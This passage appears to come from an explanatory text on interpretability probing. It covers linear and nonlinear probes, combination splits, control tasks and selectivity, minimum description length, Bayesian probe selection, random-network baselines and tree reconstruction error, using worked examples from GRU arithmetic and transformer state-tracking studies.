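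The two strategies store some of the same information. Both require the network to store the minus sign after the 8 until it has processed the 2, since the answer would be 4 rather than 12 if that sign were a plus. Finding a stored operator with a probe would therefore not be evidence for one strategy over the other.

### What the probes found

Hupkes and colleagues trained 20 gated recurrent units (GRUs). A GRU reads one symbol at a time and carries a single vector, here only 15 numbers long, from each symbol to the next. The location of the intermediate values is easy to predict because any value needed later must be in this vector. The researchers assumed that a value would appear as soon as the network had read the relevant symbol. They used linear probes because the output layer computes the answer from the vector with a linear function, which gave them a reason to expect a linear format.

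The researchers trained each GRU on expressions containing one, two, four, five or seven numbers, with 3,000 expressions of each length. They then tested the networks on expressions with up to nine numbers, the longest of which had 33 symbols. Most of the GRUs also performed well on lengths they were not trained on, although their errors grew slowly as the expressions became longer.

Hupkes and colleagues first looked at plots of individual units in the best GRU. Two of the 15 units changed sharply whenever the cumulative mode switched, but one of them hardly affected the answer. Such plots can also miss a value spread over several units. The researchers therefore trained probes to predict the result that each strategy would hold after every symbol, and another probe to predict the cumulative mode.

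The probe for the cumulative result did much better than the one for the recursive result. Over 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the cumulative probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the values that its strategy required, while the recursive probe's had a correlation of 0.52. The probe for the mode had an accuracy between 0.98 and 1.0 on expressions with up to five numbers, and 0.93 on those with nine.

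The fit was imperfect because the values the probe read off changed a little at every symbol, whereas under the cumulative strategy the total should stay the same until the next number and then jump. This assumption about timing was too strict, so Hupkes and colleagues suggested revising the strategy to take in information more gradually.

The probe for the cumulative result also did very well on left-branching expressions, such as ( ( ( 8 − 5 ) − 7 ) − 2 ), and poorly on right-branching ones, such as ( 8 − ( 5 − ( 7 − 2 ) ) ). This is surprising, because the cumulative strategy needs its stored modes only for left-branching expressions. The good fit on left-branching expressions is also weak evidence for the cumulative strategy over the recursive one, because both require the same intermediate results. In the left-branching example, both hold 8, 3, −4 and −6 after the four numbers. In the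 right-branching example, the recursive strategy holds 8, 5, 7 and 5, while the cumulative one holds 8, 3, 10 and 8. The GRUs' own answers were also much worse on right-branching expressions, so the probe's failures on them may partly reflect the network's errors.

Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU roughly follows the cumulative strategy and is unlikely to use a fully recursive one. The correlations over mixed expressions support this, but right-branching expressions remain unexplained.

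### When the format is wrong

The format of a value is harder to predict in the middle layers of a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, than in the GRU. A probe that assumes the wrong format can miss a value that is present. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Google's Gemma 2 2B three-digit additions such as "327+471" and trained probes to predict the first digit of the model's answer from its internal states at the equals sign.

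One probe computed a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state and rounded it to the nearest digit. It performed poorly in all 26 layers. Another used two weighted sums as the coordinates of a point in a plane and converted the point's angle into a digit:

digit = θ × 10 / 2π.

This circular probe reached an accuracy of about 92% in the last few layers. The weighted sum needed a single direction in which the digit steadily increases, and a circle has no such direction because 9 lies next to 0. A classifier with separate weights for each of the ten digits did about as well as the circular probe, because it doesn't assume that the digits lie in order along a line. If Sun and colleagues had tried only the single weighted sum, they might have concluded that the model's internal states did not contain the digit.

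Earlier probes could read the values of numbers from the embedding layer only inaccurately, which similarly suggested that language models represent numbers imprecisely. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) used a probe that compares each embedding with sine and cosine waves of the number. It recovered the whole numbers from 0 to 999 with nearly perfect accuracy in most of the models they tested. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little of the wave pattern. This model still got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong, so its embeddings probably encode numbers in a different format rather than lacking the information.

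If a theory allows internal states to have any format, no result could count against it. Allowing any composition function has the same effect. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any deep neural network if any format is allowed. In its experiments, even networks with random weights matched the proposed algorithms almost perfectly.

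Linear formats are the usual compromise. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), later parts of a network can plausibly use a linearly decodable value with ease. Small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols sometimes use clearly non-linear formats, but as of that paper, no pretrained large language model was known to hold a causally relevant variable in a non-linear format. The circle of digits is consistent with this, since a linear map is enough to find the plane that contains it, although reading the angle takes a further step.

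### Four ways to track a sequence of rearrangements

Rival accounts of a transformer can disagree about the layer at which a value appears, as well as about the value itself. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, studied this with a task in which each input token rearranges a row of three or five objects. If the objects start in the order ABC, a token that swaps the first two produces BAC, and a token that then swaps the last two produces BCA. The model has to give the current order after each of 100 tokens. As with composition in language, the same tokens can produce different results in a different sequence.

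Li and colleagues took four algorithms that could solve the task and worked out what a linear probe should find in each layer if the model used them:

- Sequential: the model applies one rearrangement per layer. The order after token t becomes available at layer t, so a probe at layer 5 could read only the first five of the 100 orders.
- Parallel: the model computes all 100 orders within a fixed number of layers, after which a probe could read every one of them.
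- Associative: the model combines neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then fours, then eights. This gives the right result because (ab)(cd) is the same as doing a, b, c and d in turn. A probe at layer 5 could read about 2⁵ = 32 of the orders.
- Parity-associative: the model first computes the parity of every order and then works out the rest associatively.

An order has odd or even parity depending on how many swaps of two objects it takes to reach it. To find the parity, the model only has to count how many of the rearrangements so far were odd. The sequence of the rearrangements doesn't matter, so a fixed number of layers is enough for any number of rearrangements.

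All four algorithms imply that the final layer holds the right order, so a probe there could not distinguish them. The number of orders a probe can read in earlier layers distinguishes the sequential and parallel algorithms from the two associative ones. That number grows the same way for both associative algorithms, because each doubles the stretch of tokens it has combined. A probe for parity can distinguish these two, because parity is decodable early at all 100 positions under the parity-associative algorithm but no earlier than the order itself under the associative algorithm.

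Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, some pretrained on ordinary text and others starting from random weights. Their main results came from a pretrained Pythia model with 160 million parameters. In every model, the order probe's accuracy rose roughly exponentially with depth. Parity was decodable from early layers onwards in some models, but only in the final layer or not at all in others. The results match the two associative algorithms, and the researchers found no evidence of the sequential or parallel ones. Replacing internal states with those from other inputs sorted the models into the same two groups.

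The parity-associative algorithm also gives a more exact prediction. Three objects have six possible orders, three odd and three even. If a model has computed only the parity, a probe for the order should therefore assign the right order a probability of 1/3. The probe assigned this probability at about the second layer of the parity-associative models.

In some models, parity was not decodable from the final layer even though that layer held the right order, which determines parity. The format of the representation could again explain this. Suppose the vectors for the six orders formed a regular hexagon, with odd and even orders at alternate corners. A linear classifier could pick out each corner, but no straight line would separate the odd corners from the even ones. Parity's absence from the last layer is therefore weaker evidence against the parity-associative algorithm than its early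 appearance is for it.

Two models with the same architecture and training data could still learn different algorithms if they saw the data in a different order, so a researcher who has tested one cannot assume the result holds for the other. Li and colleagues also stress that their layer-by-layer patterns are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms, and that the models' actual mechanisms are probably more complicated.

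In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) followed up on the role of parity by training small transformers from scratch on similar tasks. Some of these models learned to track only part of the current state. In one task, the inputs and results were the 12 rearrangements of four objects that take an even number of swaps. These results fall into three classes of four. As with parity, the class depends only on which rearrangements have occurred, not their order.

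From the 17th token to the 100th, the model predicted the right class 99.96% of the time but the exact member only 24.98% of the time, about the rate expected from choosing at random among the class's four members. Linear probes could read the class from the internal states but were close to chance on the member. A successful probe for the class is compatible with both full and partial tracking, so a probe for the member was needed to distinguish them. In further tests on several such tasks, the models tracked the first stretch of tokens exactly, but after that, shuffling the earlier inputs changed their predictions very little. To that extent, these models resembled vector addition, which ignores order.

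### Choosing values on which rivals disagree

To compare two accounts, a researcher should list the values that each requires at every location and probe for those that differ. Finding a value that both accounts require doesn't favour either one.

Whether a probe can distinguish the two accounts depends as much on the choice of expressions as on the choice of values. In the table for ( 8 − ( ( 5 − 7 ) − 2 ) ), the recursive and cumulative results differ after 8 of the 13 symbols, and their correlation is only 0.07. For the left-branching ( ( ( 8 − 5 ) − 7 ) − 2 ), the correlation is 1, so a probe that predicts one result perfectly also predicts the other. A dataset with many left-branching expressions would therefore give both accounts high scores even if the network followed only one of them. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the probe's accuracy separately for the symbols at which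 the accounts disagree.

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the limits of looking only for the values that one account predicts. The researchers gave Llama 3.2-3B, a small Meta model, expressions such as "2*(3+4)=" and looked for the intermediate result, here 7. They applied the model's final output step to the internal states of earlier layers to see which token each state favoured. The intermediate result ranked first in at least one layer between 16 and 27 for 63.6% of the 4,401 expressions that the model answered correctly.

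This fits a model that evaluates the bracket first. Multiplying out the bracket also gives 14, but with intermediate values of 6 and 8 instead of 7, and Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues did not look for the values that such an alternative method would produce. They also trained a linear probe, which could predict the intermediate result from just after the first layer onwards. However, for a sum like 3 + 4, a linear probe can do the addition itself if the internal state contains the two numbers separately.

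A value that distinguishes two accounts may not distinguish either from a third. Suppose the GRU kept separate totals for the numbers it adds and the numbers it subtracts. After the 7 in the worked expression, these totals would be 15 and 5. A linear probe could subtract the second from the first and read 10, as if the network kept a single cumulative total. To test the account with two totals, a researcher would also have to probe for 15, because only that account requires the value and the cumulative strategy does not.

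*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to English texts. In one example, Box 1 contains a peach and Box 5 contains a book. Someone then puts a watch into Box 1 and moves an apple there from Box 0, and the text ends with "Box 1 contains the". A model might update a record of all seven boxes as it reads, or it might gather the contents of Box 1 only when it has to complete the last sentence. Both accounts imply that the peach's location is decodable at the final "the", but only the first implies that the book's location is also decodable there.

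In CodeLlama-13B, Meta's code model, linear probes at that token predicted whether an object was in the box in question with an accuracy near 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. When probes were trained to predict the location of any object mentioned in the text, accuracy stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. Other probes reliably detected whether the text had mentioned an object at all. Some information about the other objects therefore reached the final token, but the probes could not recover which boxes they were in. This is evidence against a complete record at that token. Probes at "the" gave better results than probes at the other tokens tried in the question or at the full stop before it.

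The model could still have applied the changes to Box 1 one at a time in successive layers. If so, the box's earlier contents should be most decodable in earlier layers, with the peach alone peaking before the peach with the watch. Tang and colleagues instead found that the earlier contents were less decodable than the final ones, and that decodability peaked in about the same layers for both. Probes should have some success on the earlier contents anyway, because the peach is in the box throughout.

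Tang and colleagues contrast this result with the gradual combination that Li and colleagues found. They suspect the results differ because their own texts name the objects that each change affects, so the model can retrieve the names at the end without updating the box's contents along the way. In Li and colleagues' rearrangement task, the model has to combine the inputs to work out the current order.

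## Building the data and choosing the probe

Once a researcher has decided which value to look for, and at which token and layer, she needs labelled sentences and a probe. A poor choice of either can produce a high score even if the internal states do not contain the value.

### Labels and sentences

The labels should come from the theory under test. For the arithmetic networks, a short program could compute what the recursive and cumulative strategies would store after each symbol. For English, the researcher must work out what the account implies for each sentence. Suppose that, on one account, understanding "The nurse helped the tourist" requires assigning the role of helper to the nurse and helped to the tourist. On a rival account, the model only registers which words occur and relies on who usually helps whom. The two accounts predict the same roles for this sentence but different roles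 for "The tourist helped the nurse", so the dataset needs many sentences in which people take unusual roles. Each noun's label is the role the first account assigns it.

Nothing simpler than the role should predict the label. In the following four sentences, the noun, its position and the length of the sentence are all uninformative:

- The nurse helped the tourist last night.
- The tourist helped the nurse last night.
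- The tourist was helped by the nurse.
- The nurse was helped by the tourist.

The nurse is the helper in two of the sentences, and the tourist is the helper in the other two. The first noun is the helper only in the sentences with "last night", which makes them seven words long, like the others.

If each token can attend only to earlier tokens, the researcher has to read the first noun's role from a later token. The example below assumes a model such as Google's BERT (2018), where each token can attend to tokens on both sides, so the probe can use each noun's own state.

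Topic is harder to control in natural text. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to predict language learners' proficiency from a model's internal states for their writing. On texts from the same source as the training data, the probes' agreement with the true levels was on average 0.141 higher than a baseline's, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On texts from other sources, the advantage fell to 0.043. The paper argues that the probes had picked up the texts' language and topic rather than the writers' proficiency.

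### Seen words in unseen combinations

Suppose a researcher collects 300 natural sentences about one person helping another, and six nouns occur in them as follows:

| Noun | Times as helper | Times as helped | Roles in training under a combination split |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 90 | 10 | helper |
| guide | 90 | 10 | helper |
| tourist | 10 | 90 | helped |
| child | 10 | 90 | helped |
| neighbour | 50 | 50 | both |
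| cousin | 50 | 50 | both |

If she divides the sentences into training and test sets at random, both sets will have roughly these proportions. A probe could then ignore the rest of the sentence and memorise each noun's usual role. It would correctly classify about 360 of the 400 uses of the first four nouns and half of the 200 uses of the last two, for a total of 460 out of 600, or 77%. Since guessing gets 50%, she might wrongly conclude that the role is decodable.

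A combination split instead keeps certain pairs of noun and role out of the training set. She moves every sentence in which a nurse or guide is helped, or a tourist or child helps, to the test set, and scores the probe on those 40 uses. The training set still includes all six nouns and both roles. The probe that memorised each noun's usual role now gets all 40 wrong, while a probe that detects the role itself should still do well.

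The neighbour and the cousin matter because they appear in both roles during training. Without them, the noun would predict the role perfectly, and training would not favour a probe that detects the role over one that detects the noun. Even with them, the noun remains a useful cue in training, so a low score could mean that the probe relied on the noun even though the role was also available. She can reduce this risk by removing some of the common pairs from the training set, and can repeat the test with other pairs withheld.

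A combination split is useful even if every noun is equally common in both roles. With a random split, a flexible probe could learn a list of cases, such as "nurse, before the verb, with a tourist", much like the speaker in Evans's example who has 100 separate entries. Such a list doesn't help with combinations held out of the training data.

A stricter alternative is a split in which the two sets share no words. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, divided the vocabulary this way, with 65% of the words for training and 35% for testing. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) similarly tested some of its probes only on word sequences absent from training, so that memorising sequences could not help. But a probe that fails on new words may do so only because it cannot handle unfamiliar vectors.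 Compositional accounts make their clearest predictions about familiar words in new arrangements, as when someone who has learned "Zoe is happy" understands "Zoe is sad", and a combination split tests these predictions directly.

### What each probe family assumes

Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does My Representation Capture X?* that every probe architecture imposes an assumption about structure. They recommend choosing the architecture based on plots of the data and a hypothesis about how the vectors relate to the labels.

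With several labels, a linear probe gives each one a score, Ah + b, and relies on flat boundaries just as the logistic probe for tense did. A multilayer probe adds one or more hidden layers. With one, it computes

W₂ g(W₁h),

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and g replaces every negative number with 0. This allows for curved or broken boundaries.

Suppose one number in h, x, is 1 if the subject is singular and −1 if it is plural, and another number, y, encodes the same for the verb. The subject and verb agree when x = y. No straight line separates the matching pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from the mismatched pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so a linear probe fails. A multilayer probe can compute |x + y| − |x − y|, which is 2 for a match and −2 for a mismatch. However, the model may never have compared the two numbers. If the account being tested is that the model compares them, the multilayer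 probe has performed the step that the researcher wanted to find in the model.

Pairwise probes test for relations between tokens. To find the word that governs token i grammatically, a bilinear probe gives every token j the score hⱼᵀAhᵢ and picks the token with the highest score. The score is a weighted sum of products of one entry from hⱼ and one from hᵢ, with weights from the matrix A. This method assumes that the two tokens' vectors contain compatible features.

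The structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced in 2019, makes a geometrical assumption. It looks for a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

is the number of steps between words i and j in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The nurse helped the tourist", "nurse" and "tourist" are each one step from "helped" and so two steps from each other. They are also two steps apart in "The tourist helped the nurse". The structural probe could therefore test an account's claims about grouping, but not its claims about who helped whom.

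### Simple or powerful probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, give the main argument for simple probes. If the vectors preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them, so we learn little about the model from its success.

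Hewitt and Liang also found a case where a probe's flexibility seemed to cause mistakes. Their multilayer probe often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the corpus treats it as singular. The linear probe made this error less often. They suspect that the multilayer probe combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun into a category that did not apply.

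Immer and colleagues describe the argument for powerful probes as being that linear probes reveal little about what the vectors encode in other formats. Some researchers also prefer powerful probes because of information theory, on the grounds that a vector cannot contain more about a sentence than the sentence itself does. Hewitt and Liang's results give some support to this side. Even after they restricted their probes to limit memorisation, the best multilayer probe found the governing word 92.8% of the time, compared with 91.0% for the bilinear probe.

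The best choice of probe depends partly on what the researcher wants to show. If a linear probe finds the value, it is less likely that the probe computed the value itself. If a powerful probe with enough training data fails to find the value, this rules against more of the formats in which the model might encode it than a linear probe's failure would. An account might pass or fail, so testing it calls for a range of probes. Ferreira and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the complexity of the probe, and they find comparisons between models more convincing if they hold across the whole range.

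### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. For the task of predicting parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45 labels as the real task. If "walk" receives the label for adjectives, it keeps that label in every sentence. Nothing about grammar predicts these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

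selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They used ELMo, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions with recurrent networks, and trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences. Their results for its first contextual layer, in percent, were:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
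| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes have nearly the same accuracy, but the largest could memorise almost all the random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is poor evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not reliably make the multilayer probes more selective on this task.

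Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) than on its first, but its selectivity was higher there, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe guess their part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble natural language, because a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb in it. The best possible probe for such a task is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control task is due only to the probe. Its own method, which obtains the labels by prompting a language model, scored 74.48% on a control task, so it was the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another of the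 paper's tests had ranked it the most selective.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms of AI models, still presents selectivity as a check on probes and says that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This is too strong, since a control task only checks for the shortcut it is designed to detect. For instance, assigning random labels to words cannot reveal that a probe relies on position.

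The control should therefore match the likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a model's written-out reasoning would recover the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 of the main probes had positive selectivity, with means of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Selectivity here is based on the probability that the probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, not on accuracy.

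### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy although one needs far more data or far more precise weights. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure the effort as well as the result. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the internal states x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the right label for state xᵢ the probability p(yᵢ | xᵢ), she needs

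L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. A label costs one bit if the probe gives it a probability of 1/2 and two bits if it gives 1/4. Without a probe, each label costs log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels.

Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message has to account for that too. In the online code, Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses hers to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, for a total of

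L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the labels in the next.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 labels with two possible values, and Alice sends them in blocks of 100, 400 and 500. The first block takes 100 bits. If the vectors encode the property clearly, a probe trained on those 100 labels might give each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and, after retraining, 0.95 in the third. The total is about 100 + 61 + 37 = 198 bits. If the probe has to memorise many separate cases, it might do no better than chance in the second block and only reach 0.95 in the third. The total is then about 100 + 400 + 37 = 537 bits, even though both probes do equally well on the third block.

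Voita and Titov's other method, the variational code, charges for the probe's weights directly:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

α is a distribution over possible weights on which Alice and Bob agree in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term measures, in bits, how far training has moved the weights from α. The second is the average cost of the labels when the weights come from β. Weights that need not be precise cost little.

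They tested both methods on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a probe that had two hidden layers. At ELMo's embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random labels than for the parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%), but the random labels also needed a longer code. The variational code took 267 kilobits for the random labels and 163 for the parts of speech, and the online code took 302 and 173. Across 10 configurations of the probe, accuracy at this layer was higher for the random labels in 8, but the code was always shorter for the parts of speech.

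The variational method also removed units that the probe didn't need. At ELMo's next layer, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 for the random labels. The researcher thus learns how large a probe the task requires without choosing a size by hand.

### Letting the data choose the probe

Immer and colleagues select probes by their Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a probe family gives to the labels, averaged over all the weights that it allows:

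p(labels | h, P) = ∫ p(labels | w, h) p(w | P) dw.

h stands for the internal states, w for the probe's weights, and P for a probe family together with a prior, which gives how plausible each setting of the weights is before training. The researcher computes this number for each family and keeps the family with the highest value.

A small example shows why this penalises unnecessary flexibility. Suppose four sentences have the labels 1, 1, 0, 0, and each rule gives the label it predicts a probability of 0.9. A simple family contains two equally plausible rules, one predicting 1, 1, 0, 0 and the other 0, 0, 1, 1. Its evidence is ½ × 0.9⁴ + ½ × 0.1⁴, or about 0.33. A flexible family contains a rule for each of the 16 possible sequences. One of these rules predicts all four labels correctly, but the family's evidence is the average over all 16, which is only 1/16, or about 0.06. If the labels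 were instead 1, 0, 1, 0, both simple rules would get two of them wrong, and the simple family's evidence would fall to 0.9² × 0.1², or about 0.008, which is lower than the flexible family's 0.06.

Immer and colleagues applied the method to 28 tasks, comparing linear probes with probes that had one or two hidden layers. The evidence never favoured random vectors over those of a trained model, although comparisons of accuracy in earlier studies had done so. Except with random vectors, the method usually selected a nonlinear probe for tasks about words and grammatical relations, which counts against choosing linear probes by default. Linear probes can also overfit, as one did on German parts of speech when its penalty on large weights was too weak.

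The best probe also varied between models, so Immer and colleagues compare each model using its own best probe. In this comparison, fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context, did better than BERT on tense and on all the Turkish word-level tasks. For two tasks about whole texts, the evidence for trained models was barely higher than for random vectors, perhaps because averaging over a text's tokens had removed the relevant information.

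Description length and Bayesian evidence penalize probes that need many weights or much data to succeed, but neither can correct a badly designed dataset. If nurses usually help and tourists usually receive help, a probe can exploit that simple regularity with few weights and little data. The researcher needs baselines to measure how well a probe can do using such regularities alone.

### Word vectors, untrained networks and nonsense words

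If a value depends on several words, a probe should do better with contextual states than with single-word vectors from the embedding layer. Researchers can also give the model a single word instead of the whole sentence. In one such test in *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), accuracy was high only when the input was the target word and was at chance for other words. This suggests that any information about the target found at those other words in the full sentence came from context.

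An improvement over single-word vectors doesn't show that the model learned to combine the words. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained embedding layer and gave the layers above it random weights. For labelling grammatical relations, probe accuracy was 80.9% on the embedding layer, 90.3% on the first random layer and 94.0% on the first trained layer. More than two thirds of the gain from context therefore required no training above the embeddings. A random network still mixes information from neighbouring words, and the probe can learn to use the mixture.

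Description length usually separated the trained network from the random one. An exception was the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing, where the variational code was slightly longer for ELMo's second trained layer than for its random counterpart, at 56.8 kilobits against 54.3. The online code was shorter for the trained layer, as expected, at 55 kilobits against 65.

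*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the large number of regions tested. The paper argues that research on AI models has similar problems, and proposes comparing each result with those of networks that have the same architecture but random weights. If B is the number of random networks, then

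p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The smallest possible p with 100 networks is 1/101.

The paper used this test to compare BERT with 100 random networks. Probes for whether a film review was positive or negative did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from the random networks at any layer. Individual words such as "awful" reveal a lot about a review, and random layers may preserve enough of them for a probe to use. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already available in the word embeddings. The test measures whether training added something that a probe can use, so failing it does not show that a value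 is absent.

Random networks are sometimes weaker baselines. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for interpretable features in larger, newer models, which is a different task from probing. With random weights, none of 175 candidate features reached the paper's threshold in Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 did in Mistral 7B.

Another baseline removes the words' meanings. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, trained probes to recover grammatical trees from ordinary sentences. They then tested the probes on similar sentences in which they had replaced many words with invented ones that had suitable endings, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The replacements left the trees unchanged, so a probe that detected only grammar should have done equally well.

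All the probes did worse. For one type, the share of correct connections between words fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, although BERT still scored 20.4 points above the best word-vector baseline. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over a baseline that always guessed the most common tree for a sentence's length shrank by 53%. GPT-2 did worse than a baseline that connected each word to the next.

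Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack grammar, because the probes had never encountered invented words in training and may have learned to rely on meaning even though purely grammatical information was available. Training the probes on invented words would have been a better test, but there were too few such words. This baseline suits compositional claims about how words are grouped, but it cannot test claims about meanings that depend on the particular words.

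### What to report

Others can judge a probing result only if they know what else could have produced it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state which behaviour and inputs they are explaining, which explanations they allowed, how well the best one fits, how uncertain the result is, and which alternatives they compared it with. They should also state whether the claim is descriptive or causal.

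In the nurse and tourist example, this means publishing the sentences, the rule that assigns the roles, and a list of the pairs withheld from training. The researcher should report accuracy on the withheld pairs separately, next to the scores for the embedding layer, untrained networks and a suitable control task. She should also report every probe family and size she tried, how she chose among them, and how much the scores varied between random starting weights.

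She should report results for all the layers and tokens she examined, not only the best. With 24 layers and 5 tokens, she would run 120 tests, and at the usual threshold of 0.05 about 6 would be significant by chance even if no internal state contained the role. She can correct for this statistically, or choose the layer on one set of sentences and report the score on another.

Her conclusion should match what she measured. Her data could support the claim that a linear probe at layer 8 predicts the role for unseen pairs better in the trained model than in untrained networks. The claim that the model assigns roles to nouns goes further, because decoding the role does not show whether the model uses it.

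## Testing whether phrase vectors are built from their parts

The probes described so far predict a label, such as a noun's role, from the model's vectors. Another kind of probe predicts one vector from others. For example, a researcher records a model's vectors for "green", "eggs" and "green eggs", then fits an operation that approximates the phrase's vector from the vectors for the two words. Such a probe tests a composition function directly. To test whether phrase vectors are sums of word vectors, the researcher uses addition as the probe and measures how far its predictions are from the model's phrase vectors.

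### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas calls this distance tree reconstruction error. The researcher supplies a tree for each phrase that shows which parts combine, such as ((green eggs) (and ham)). She also chooses an operation * from a restricted family and a measure δ of the distance between two vectors. Each word w then gets an adjustable vector η_w, and the method builds a vector f̂ for every phrase from the bottom of its tree upwards:

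f̂(w) = η_w for a single word,
f̂(⟨a, b⟩) = f̂(a) * f̂(b) for a phrase made of a and b.

An algorithm adjusts the word vectors, and any free parameters in *, to bring f̂ as close as possible to the model's vectors f. The remaining distance for a phrase x, δ(f(x), f̂(x)), is its tree reconstruction error, and a dataset's error is the average over its phrases. The error is zero for every phrase exactly when f(x) = f(xₐ) * f(x_b) always holds.

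The method searches for the word vectors that give the lowest error, which makes a low error easier to reach. In the earlier example, addition predicted (−2, 12) for "old wine" from the vectors for "red wine", "old car" and "red car". Suppose the model's vector for "old wine" is (2, 8). The prediction is then off by (4, −4), a squared distance of 32. If the researcher instead fits addition to all four phrases together, the best word vectors spread the mismatch evenly, so each phrase is off by 1 in both components and the mean squared distance is only 2.

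Andreas describes his measure as a training loss, so it corresponds to the 2, not the 32. A stricter procedure is to fix the family of operations, fit it on some phrases, and measure the error on others, chosen by a combination split.

### Excluding every operation that ignores order

Sometimes a researcher can exclude a whole family without fitting anything. Suppose a model's vector for "dog bites man" is (2.4, 1.1) and its vector for "man bites dog" is (1.1, 2.4). A function that ignores both order and grouping receives the same three word vectors in each case, so it must return the same vector c for both sentences. Its mean squared error is

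½ (‖(2.4, 1.1) − c‖² + ‖(1.1, 2.4) − c‖²).

This is smallest when c is the midpoint, (1.75, 1.75). Each sentence is then off by 0.65 in both components, so the error is 0.65² + 0.65² = 0.845. No choice of word vectors or number of adjustable weights can lower it. For any such pair of sentences, the minimum error is a quarter of the squared distance between their vectors.

Whether 0.845 is a large error depends on the noise. A model with fixed weights normally gives the same text the same vector every time, so noise here means variation the account isn't meant to explain, such as the effect of the preceding text. Suppose placing various neutral sentences before "dog bites man" moves its vector by a mean squared distance of 0.05. An error of 0.845 is then far too large to be noise, and the researcher can exclude addition, component-by-component multiplication and everything else in the class,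 at least for this pair. If the noise were 1.0, she couldn't exclude any of them. In practice she would use many pairs.

She still doesn't know which function the model uses. If "dog" is (1, 0) and "man" is (0, 1), each of the following fits both sentences exactly, with the constant as the contribution of "bites":

- 1.3 × subject + (1.1, 1.1)
- (2.4, 2.4) − 1.3 × object
- 1.5 × subject + 0.2 × object + (0.9, 0.9)

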